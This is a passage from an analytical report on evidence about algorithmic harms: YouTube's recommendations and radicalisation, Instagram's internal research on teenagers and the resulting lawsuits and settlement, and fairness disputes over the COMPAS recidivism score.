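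These records show what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them. People reached 41% of far-right videos from other websites, 36% from another YouTube video and 8% from YouTube's homepage, which also displays recommendations. Recommendations could therefore account for around 44% of the views. The analysis of sessions would also miss someone whose opinions changed over a year of short visits, and four in five sessions consisted of a single video.

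Another study of the earlier period supports the critics more. Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly 6 million YouTube commenters and found that those who commented on milder anti-progressive channels were more likely to comment later on white nationalist "alt-right" channels. This method cannot separate the influence of the recommendations from the commenters' own preferences, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

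Between July and December 2020, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and the recommendations they were shown (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, 2022). Only 6% of participants watched any video from a channel that experts had classed as extremist, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. Chen and colleagues counted a "rabbit hole" only when a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of video visits. But when people were already watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations led to another one.

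Researchers have also used automated accounts to follow YouTube's recommendations. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues compared automated accounts with real people in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They used the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right channels, and had four accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, and the difference was largest for the heaviest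 viewers of far-right material.

The two results are compatible, since recommendations can lean to one side and still be milder than what a committed viewer would choose. But the second study treats people's real choices as their own preferences, so its comparison would not detect whether recommendations in 2017 had helped to form those preferences.

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change opinions. In three experiments, they built a copy of YouTube and gave people either balanced or slanted recommendations for videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the slanted version, three of every four recommended videos took the same side as the last one. A fourth experiment showed some people a series of increasingly extreme videos. Across the four experiments, which had 8,883 participants, slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their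 opinions. In one of the few exceptions, the opinions of moderates in one group moved by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The team deliberately made the slant stronger than YouTube's own, which partly answers the objection that the company had already fixed its system. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, so the results cannot rule out an effect that builds up over months. For ethical reasons, the team also avoided subjects closer to the original complaint, such as white nationalism and scepticism about vaccines.

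Another problem with studies carried out after 2019 is that the earlier system may already have shaped the viewing habits of the people they observe. Suppose a man began watching an extremist channel in 2017 because YouTube recommended it, and then subscribed. In the 2020 data he would appear as someone who seeks out extremist videos, and the definition of a rabbit hole would exclude him. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their measures of participants' hostility towards women and Black people date from late 2018, before the fix but after more than six years of ranking by watch time. Settling the question would require records of what YouTube recommended to particular people before 2019 and what they watched afterwards.

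### The test of user controls

YouTube also gives viewers buttons for rejecting recommendations, which could in principle let each viewer correct their own. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested these buttons with 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?* Its browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, none.

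Engadget reported that the most effective of four YouTube controls, "Don't recommend channel," prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, the "dislike" button 12%, and "not interested" 11%.

According to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube objected that the test did not account for how its controls work. The objection is partly fair for the weakest buttons, because someone who dislikes one video about vaccines may still want to see others. But many of the people Mozilla surveyed believed the controls did nothing, and learned what they could about them by trial and error. A viewer trying to avoid conspiracy videos would have had little help from the two buttons that seem most suited to doing so.

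### Shorts and other recent audits

Recent audits of Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, have found that recommendations tend to drift away from the starting subject rather than lead viewers deeper into it. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. The recommendations lost most of their connection to the subject after the first step and drifted towards entertainment. The drift lasted longer when the researchers watched each video for longer. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared still images from the videos and also found drift, which differed notably between political and general topics.

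A feed that drops politics so quickly is unlikely to lead many people to political extremes, though it may make serious news harder to find. Neither audit counted conspiracy videos, so neither shows whether the rebound that Faddoul and colleagues saw has continued.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) compared a year of YouTube viewing by 52 people whose views became more extreme between two surveys with that of 286 people whose views did not. The first group watched more videos about gaming, science and technology, and vehicles, while the second watched more comedy, music and films. The first group was small and people were not randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect who they were rather than anything YouTube showed them.

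## Instagram's effects on teenagers

At Instagram, the company's own staff surveyed teenagers and ran experiments while the product stayed in use, whereas outsiders had to collect their own data to measure YouTube's conspiracy videos. The public learned of this work in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on documents from Frances Haugen. The documents described focus groups, diary studies and surveys of tens of thousands of people. In some surveys, researchers matched people's answers to records of what they had seen on Instagram.

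Instagram, which Meta owns, replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one in 2016. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, lists 19 internal studies from Haugen's documents. The dated studies run from July 2018 to March 2021, so none of those tested the ranked feed on teenagers before its release.

Two of the studies directly concern ranking. One found that people who looked for posts about eating disorders got more of them over time. The other linked posts on subjects such as fashion, beauty and relationships to users feeling worse about their bodies. Those posts made up a quarter of what all users saw and a third of what teenage girls saw. Complaints about Instagram also cover like counts, beauty filters, notifications and messages from strangers, so machine learning accounts for only part of any harm.

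### Surveys about body image

The best-known line in the documents is a slide headline: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." It comes from a November 2019 survey of 22,410 users in six countries, most of them adults. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about difficult experiences in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram. Anyone who answered yes at least once was then asked more about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

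Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure covered only girls who had already reported a problem with body image. About a third of them said Instagram made it worse, 22% said it made it better and 45.5% said it made no difference. For the other 11 issues on the slide, more girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51% said Instagram helped and 13% said it made things worse.

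The sample was also small. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides with the company's comments, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. The widely quoted "one in three" was therefore fewer than 50 girls. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could easily have been 25% or 40%.

Later surveys were much larger and did not limit the questions to people who already had a problem. In one survey of 50,590 people in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, against 26% of all users. Almost half of the girls often or always compared their appearance with other people's. These results make it hard to attribute the concern to one badly worded slide.

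None of these surveys can establish cause, as the company has said. To answer them, a girl has to compare her life with what it would have been without Instagram, which she cannot observe. The 2019 survey would also have missed a girl who was no longer lonely because of friends she had made on Instagram, which could make Instagram look worse than it is. But a company can decide what to test next without proof of cause.

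### The trial of hidden like counts

Instagram ran an experiment on like counts, a suspected cause of stress. In interviews, teenagers and young adults had described feeling stressed about likes and deleting posts that got few. In the experiment, called "Project Daisy", Instagram hid the like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. It gave this version to 12% of its monthly users from November 14 to December 25, 2019, and surveyed samples of users with and without it.

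*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reproduces the average scores. These are from the last survey, in early January 2020, which about 5,500 younger users answered:

| Question | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much did you care about the likes your posts got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
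| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

Young people with hidden like counts compared likes less but did not feel better when they looked at their feeds. The discussion paper reports that the trial had positive effects on teenagers' well-being, but the evidence is mainly users' opinions of the feature. People who had tried it were more likely to say that hidden counts would make Instagram better for them. A separate internal analysis found that hiding the counts reduced negative comparison with others by 2%.

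The trial gives much better evidence of cause than the surveys do because it was an experiment. But it tested one feature for a few weeks, so it cannot show how Instagram as a whole affects teenagers.

The change also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, and users wrote about 2% fewer comments. The research team tentatively recommended a launch on March 3, 2020, but called it "a judgment call". A later document set out the option of blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets.

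Instagram released the option to hide like counts in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on. It said that hiding the counts helped some people and annoyed others, who used likes to find popular posts. The trial supports that explanation. But as the discussion paper points out, some of the teenagers who benefited during the trial would not have chosen the setting. Teenagers on Facebook had reacted in much the same way, but the company dropped the Facebook version because older users cared little about likes and teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users.

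### The deactivation study

A more direct way to measure a product's effect is to have people stop using it. In late 2019 the company began "Project Mercury" with the survey firm Nielsen. According to Firstpost, the project drew random samples of Facebook and Instagram users who agreed to stop using the platforms, in some cases for up to a month.

The results became public in November 2025 in a court filing by lawyers for US school districts. According to an internal document quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression ...". The lawyers allege that Meta then ended the project and told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's silence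 about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts reported by Fast Company, he pointed to "expectation effects", in which people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and report that they do. The objection is fair, and it applies to every study of this kind because participants know they are taking a break from Facebook. A staff researcher still insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison.

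The quoted finding is about Facebook users in general, not teenagers on Instagram. It gives the direction of the change but not its size. Meta could have tried to reduce the problem, for example by asking people beforehand what they expected or by testing longer breaks. When Insurance Journal reported on the filing, the underlying documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them, so outsiders could not judge how serious the flaws were.

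### Béjar's survey of unwanted experiences

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned as a consultant in 2019 and worked on a survey that asked Instagram users about their experiences on the app in the past seven days. More than 200,000 people answered in 2021. Béjar told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances during that week. About a quarter had witnessed hostility towards someone because of their identity, and about a fifth had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

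These shares were far higher than Meta's public reports might suggest, because those reports used prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking the company's rules. Suppose that one view in 2,000 is of a bullying post and that a teenager sees 2,100 posts a week. If such posts are spread evenly, about 65% of teenagers will see at least one every week, yet the prevalence is only 0.05%. Prevalence also leaves out posts and messages that upset people without breaking a rule. Meta has correctly said that the two methods measure different things, but someone who read only the prevalence figures would have had little idea how often teenagers encountered upsetting or rule-breaking content.

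Teenagers who receive a sexual advance on Instagram know where it happened, so the survey does not rely on them to work out what caused their mood. Its results still depend on their memories and on who chose to answer. The survey also cannot show how many of these advances came from people Instagram had recommended, or how many a different design would have prevented.

### Safety features and an outside test

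Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists many of the changes the company has made for teenagers. The main ones, with the optional like and sensitive-content settings added, are:

| Date | Change | How it reached teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Adults cannot start private chats with teenagers they are not connected to | Automatic |
| 2021 | Private accounts for Americans under 16 | Automatic for new users, suggested to existing ones |
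| May 2021 | Hidden like counts | Optional |
| July 2021 | Limits on sensitive posts | Optional, with a stricter default for new users under 16 from August 2022 |
| 2023 | Prompts to take a break, and daily time limits | Automatic prompts, optional limits |
| September 2024 | Teen Accounts, with limits on contact and content and time controls for parents | Automatic |
| 2025 | Teen Accounts on Facebook and Messenger, and content limits inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over | Automatic |

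Meta introduced Teen Accounts almost five years after the November 2019 survey. They were the first package to combine most of these protections and apply them automatically. Meta says teenagers with these accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. *Beyond the Headlines* gives no figures for these reductions, and Meta's separate statistics on depression cover all American teenagers, not just those with the new accounts.

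In September 2025, Béjar, academic researchers and child-safety groups published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a test of 47 of Instagram's safety tools. They used test accounts to check whether each tool existed and how easily someone could get around it. Eight worked as described, nine worked with limitations, and the other 30 were ineffective or no longer available. A filter meant to catch bullying messages, for example, did not react to openly harassing phrases.

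Meta replied that the report misrepresented how its tools worked and how parents and teenagers used them, and again cited the reductions in sensitive content and unwanted contact. Both sides could be partly right. A tool that a determined tester can defeat may still protect many teenagers who never try to defeat it, and counting tools gives trivial and important ones equal weight. But a filter that fails on plain insults doesn't protect anyone from them, and Meta could have found this failure with the same simple test.

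### The verdicts and the settlement

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors decided that the company had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. They imposed $375 million in civil penalties (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said their products had harmed her as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

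In June a California judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, declared Meta a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million towards state programmes (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and required warnings on the platforms. These measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

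The largest case ended without a verdict on August 26, 2026, when Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The payment is about a twelfth of Meta's 2025 revenue. The company denied the allegations, and the judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

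Only $12 billion of Meta's settlement money is guaranteed. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If those companies accept, Meta must also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily time limit for teenagers.

Under the settlement, Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, almost seven years after it began testing hidden counts. It must also limit teenagers' daily and night-time use, stop push notifications during school hours, ban certain cosmetic-surgery filters and offer a chronological feed. Within a year it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. Instagram keeps infinite scroll, which loads new posts as the user reaches the end.

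The company's own trial suggests that hiding likes will make teenagers compare themselves less but will not noticeably improve how they feel. The chronological feed might have a larger effect on how long they spend on Instagram, since people researchers switched to one during the 2020 election used the app much less. But teenagers will have to select the feed themselves, a choice those users were not given.

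Thousands of other lawsuits continue. Settlements prevented a second Los Angeles jury from deciding two teenagers' claims. Meta settled with both teenagers in October 2026 (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)). TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Snap, the last defendant, settled soon afterwards, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. A New Mexico judge also imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October, but it concerned privacy and hate speech rather than teenagers' mental health.

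### The dispute over cause

A civil jury decides whether a company is legally responsible on the evidence before it, not how social media affects teenagers on average. The settlement did not require anyone to answer that question either. Many researchers, including teams at Oxford and the University of California, Irvine, have found only small or inconsistent links between social media and well-being.

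Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, also doubts that "addiction" is the right word for most young people's use. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), she reserves the term for a small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously disrupts their lives. Nesi thinks this narrower claim strengthens the case for holding companies responsible, because calling average use an addiction shifts attention from fixing the products' design to diagnosing individuals.

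An average can easily hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose Instagram lowers the well-being of 5% of teenagers by 10 points on a 100-point scale, raises that of 20% by 2 points and does nothing to the rest. The average falls by only 0.1 points, too little for most surveys to detect. An internal survey of 20,000 American Facebook users in 2018 fits this pattern to some extent. Between 4% and 6% of teenagers and young adults reported serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook and found hard to change, compared with 2% of people over 40. These figures again rely on people's own explanations of their troubles.

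Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch of New York University take the opposing view and argue that social media harms enough young people to affect whole populations. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* describes how they separate the question of whether ordinary use is safe for an individual teenager from the question of whether smartphones and social media caused the rise in mental illness that began in the early 2010s. Someone could reasonably think a product is unsafe but doubt that it explains that rise.

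Meta's scientific defence mostly addresses the trend in teenage depression. Meta points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with major depression fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use held steady or grew. This is evidence against the idea that depression simply follows use. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and the fall has many possible causes. Neither the fall nor the earlier rise shows by itself whether Instagram harms teenagers. Meta also says that a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine showed no population-level effect on adolescents' mental health. The report concluded only that existing research did not support the claim that social media causes such an effect.

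Long experiments on teenagers, with results reported separately for the most vulnerable, would reveal more about Instagram's effects than further surveys. Meta is one of the few organisations able to run them on a large scale. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but only to check that it carries out the agreed changes. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see the data.

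## COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial score that courts, jails and probation offices in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. The name is short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998, and agencies have used its prediction of reoffending since 2000. By 2018 they had assessed more than a million people with it, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

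In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements were correct, and no adjustment of the score could have fully satisfied both standards of fairness.

Nearly all the evidence on COMPAS comes from comparing old scores with later arrests, rather than from experiments like Instagram's trial of hidden like counts. These comparisons cannot show how people kept in jail would have behaved if a judge had released them.

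### How agencies use it

Staff fill in a questionnaire from official records and an interview. It has 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. None of the questions is about race. Most of the answers help staff choose treatment or training. The risk score uses only six inputs, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, and the company treats their weights as a trade secret.

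COMPAS gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new offence, a violent offence and a missed court date. It labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are rankings, not probabilities. When New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied people on probation in 2012, 9.1% of those with a score of 1 were arrested again, compared with 64.1% of those with a score of 10.

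Broward County, Florida, began using COMPAS in May 2008, partly to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues described the process in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010). Jail interviews took about 20 minutes, and some took place at 2:30 or 4 in the morning. After release, people with combined scores of 1 to 5 had to report in person every other month, while staff recommended electronic monitoring for those with scores of 8 to 10.

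Wisconsin chose COMPAS for its corrections officers in 2012, and judges there also saw the scores in the reports they received before sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that Northpointe had designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. An agency could thus put the score to a new use without anyone testing it for that use.

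### What the early studies checked

Northpointe built one version of its pretrial scale from the records of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). A court elsewhere would therefore need the scale to be tested on defendants from outside that county.

Such studies often came after an agency had adopted the score, and their results varied. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 California study found that the general score reached an AUC of 0.70, a conventional standard for accuracy, but the violence score did not. New York's study reported an AUC of 0.71.

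Broward County got its own validation more than two years after it began using COMPAS. Blomberg and colleagues followed 5,575 people who left jail before trial in 2009. They found no earlier research that validated COMPAS for predicting arrests or missed court dates before trial, the purpose for which the county's judges were using it. Among those whom the researchers could follow for a year, these shares had a new arrest:

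| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18.8% | 38.7% | 58.5% |
| Black | 18.2% | 38.9% | 62.7% |
| Men | 19.5% | 42.2% | 62.1% |
| Women | 11.2% | 19.6% | 51.3% |

Black and white people with the same label had similar arrest rates, and the researchers reported no significant racial differences. They did not compare the two groups' false positive rates, although they had each person's race, score and later arrests.

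In the same data, women whom COMPAS labelled medium risk had almost the same arrest rate as men it labelled low risk. The county could have fixed this by using the separate version that Northpointe sold for women, but it was not using that version in 2010 or when ProPublica investigated six years later.

Most research on such scores did not compare results by race. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools and found that most had been validated in only one or two studies, often by the tool's own developers. Desmarais found no substantial body of research on racial bias and told ProPublica, "The data do not exist." Northpointe had compared how well COMPAS ranked people within each race, and found concordance, a measure similar to AUC, of 69% for white people and 67% for black people. But a score can rank people equally well within both groups and still produce far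 more false alarms in one of them.

The missing test was easy and had been done before. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army used a table to check a different score on 532 men in a work-release programme. The score wrongly classed 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. Whiteacre urged correctional facilities to run the same check on their own scores. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, later asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study bias in scores used at sentencing, but it did not.

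### ProPublica's count

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists kept only assessments made before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, the period in Northpointe's own guide, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, including these black and white defendants:

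| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805 as medium or high risk, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had scored as low risk, was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for black defendants. Only 20% of the people flagged by the violence score were later arrested for a violent crime.

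Critics objected that ProPublica should not have treated a medium score as a prediction of crime. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious error in the sample. The journalists had applied a two-year cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to those with one, and so kept too many reoffenders. This raised the sample's overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% and distorted the positive predictive values, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

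### Why both sides were right

Northpointe's defence used the positive predictive value, which is the share of defendants with a medium or high score who were arrested again. In ProPublica's own table, this was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. If anything, these scores slightly understated the risk for black defendants. A judge could therefore read a medium or high score in much the same way for either group.

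Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two results fit together. For any score with a cut-off, four quantities obey this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. The equation follows from counting people, so it holds however the score works.

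In a hypothetical group of 1,000 black defendants matching the rounded Broward figures, the base rate is 0.51, so 510 have a new arrest. The false negative rate is 0.28, so the score flags the other 72% of them, or 367 people. The positive predictive value is 0.63, which means 37 wrong flags for every 63 correct ones, or about 216 wrong flags in total. These fall among the 490 people with no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 0.44.

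Among 1,000 white defendants, a base rate of 0.39 means that 390 have a new arrest. The false negative rate is 0.48, so the score correctly flags 203 of them. The positive predictive value is 0.59, so the score also wrongly flags about 141 of the other 610, a false positive rate of 0.23. ProPublica's exact counts give false positive rates of 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.23 for white defendants.

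If Northpointe had adjusted the score so that both groups had the same positive predictive value (0.61) and false negative rate (0.37) as the county's defendants overall, the false positive rate would still have been 0.42 for black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants, because the groups' base rates differ.

A county could instead try to equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each race. If the false positive rate were 0.32 and the false negative rate 0.37 in both groups, 67% of flagged black defendants would have a new arrest, compared with 56% of flagged white defendants. As long as the two groups have different rates of new arrest, only a perfect predictor could make both error rates and the share of flagged defendants with a new arrest equal across the groups.

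The choice between them depends partly on what a high score leads to. If it leads to jail, the false positive rate measures how often people who would not have reoffended risk being jailed. A false positive does much less harm if the score leads to drug treatment or help finding work. Chouldechova makes a similar distinction between scores that bring penalties and scores that bring support.

The base rates in the equation also measure arrests, not crimes. Police arrest black people for drug offences at almost four times the rate for white people, a figure that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid cited in their 2018 study of COMPAS. If some of that gap comes from where police look for drugs, equal positive predictive values do not mean equal criminal behaviour. Some disparities can also be avoided, because they come from the choice of what to predict. The developers of one hospital score, for example,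 could reduce its bias by predicting something else.

### Untrained people and a two-question model

Dressel and Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people. They recruited 400 people online and gave them short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants that included age, sex and criminal history. The participants' pooled answers were correct for 67% of the defendants, and COMPAS was correct for 65.2%. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reported that a simple model using only age and the number of previous convictions was also about 67% accurate. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct about 52% of the time.

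People's error rates also differed by race. According to PBS's *Criminal sentencing algorithm no more accurate than random people on the internet*, people missed 40.3% of white reoffenders and 29.2% of black reoffenders, while COMPAS missed 47.9% and 30.9%, respectively. Replacing the score with human judgement would not by itself have removed the disparity.

The company replied that the study had confused the long questionnaire with the six inputs to the risk score. It also suspected that the researchers had built and tested the two-question model on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. The first point is a useful correction, but it makes the study's result less surprising, because the two most informative inputs may well predict reoffending almost as accurately as all six.

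Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, a group of researchers and officials with no ties to the company, raised a stronger objection in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They noted that participants saw only the most relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Participants could also earn a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. A judge has to read through much more material, some of it misleading, and rarely learns what a defendant did later.

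Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under the original conditions, the participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The researchers' own model, given the same five facts, was right 68% of the time, which suggests that a short formula can match COMPAS.

People did worse in other conditions. When they predicted violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, they were 60% accurate without feedback and 83% accurate with it. COMPAS was 89% accurate, although predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been just as accurate.

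A ranking test gives stronger evidence for statistical scores. In data from a south-western state, 9% of people returned to prison. Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions and no feedback. The half of the group that participants judged riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The half rated riskiest by the Level of Service Inventory, a rival of COMPAS, contained 74%, and the half rated riskiest by a simple statistical model contained 80%. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. Also, none of the participants was deciding a real case. Together, the experiments support using a statistical score but give little reason to prefer a secret one.

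### The Loomis ruling

The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS, brought by Eric Loomis, was before the Wisconsin Supreme Court when ProPublica published its findings. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in custody and five under supervision.

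Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula. A psychologist testifying for him said the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. In July 2016 the court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his answers to the 21 questions in the report and argue that the resulting scores were wrong.

Loomis also objected to the score's use of gender. The court allowed gender to be used because men and women reoffend at different rates and a score that ignores this will misclassify both. Broward County's figures for women support that reasoning.

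The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn them that:

- the company keeps the weights secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk people, not particular individuals;
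- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

These warnings came four years after Wisconsin adopted COMPAS and 16 years after agencies began using its prediction of reoffending. They changed the instructions to judges but not the score, so they could reduce harm only if judges used the score differently. They also give judges little help in doing so, because learning that studies have "raised questions" is much less useful than learning that the false positive rates in one county were 45% and 23%.

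Judges can easily meet the requirement for independent reasons after the fact. The trial judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and a judge who has seen a high score cannot decide again without knowing it.

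### Judges, scores and the alternative

These cases provide little direct evidence of how closely judges follow COMPAS. Blomberg and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much Broward's first-appearance judge relied on it. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

Experiments with online volunteers suggest that adding a person to the decision does not reliably correct a score's errors. In one, participants who saw a score's predictions still did worse than the score alone. Seeing the predictions also raised their risk estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. In another, paying people to be accurate did not make them respond more to a machine's advice, but paying them to follow it did. Judges may behave differently because they have training and know that their decisions affect real people.

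Supporters of risk scores say critics should compare the scores with the decisions judges make without them. Holsinger and colleagues cite decades of research, including several reviews that pool many studies, in which statistical tools predicted better than unaided professionals. Judges working from intuition had also produced racial disparities in pretrial release before Broward bought COMPAS. A judge's reasoning is no easier to inspect than a secret formula, and nobody can calculate a judge's false positive rate without a recorded prediction for every defendant.

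This is a good argument against abolishing scores, but most of the research behind it measures the accuracy of predictions. A better prediction helps defendants or the public only if it leads to better decisions. To find out whether scores improve decisions, researchers would have to compare releases, new arrests and time in jail in similar courts that do and don't use a score.

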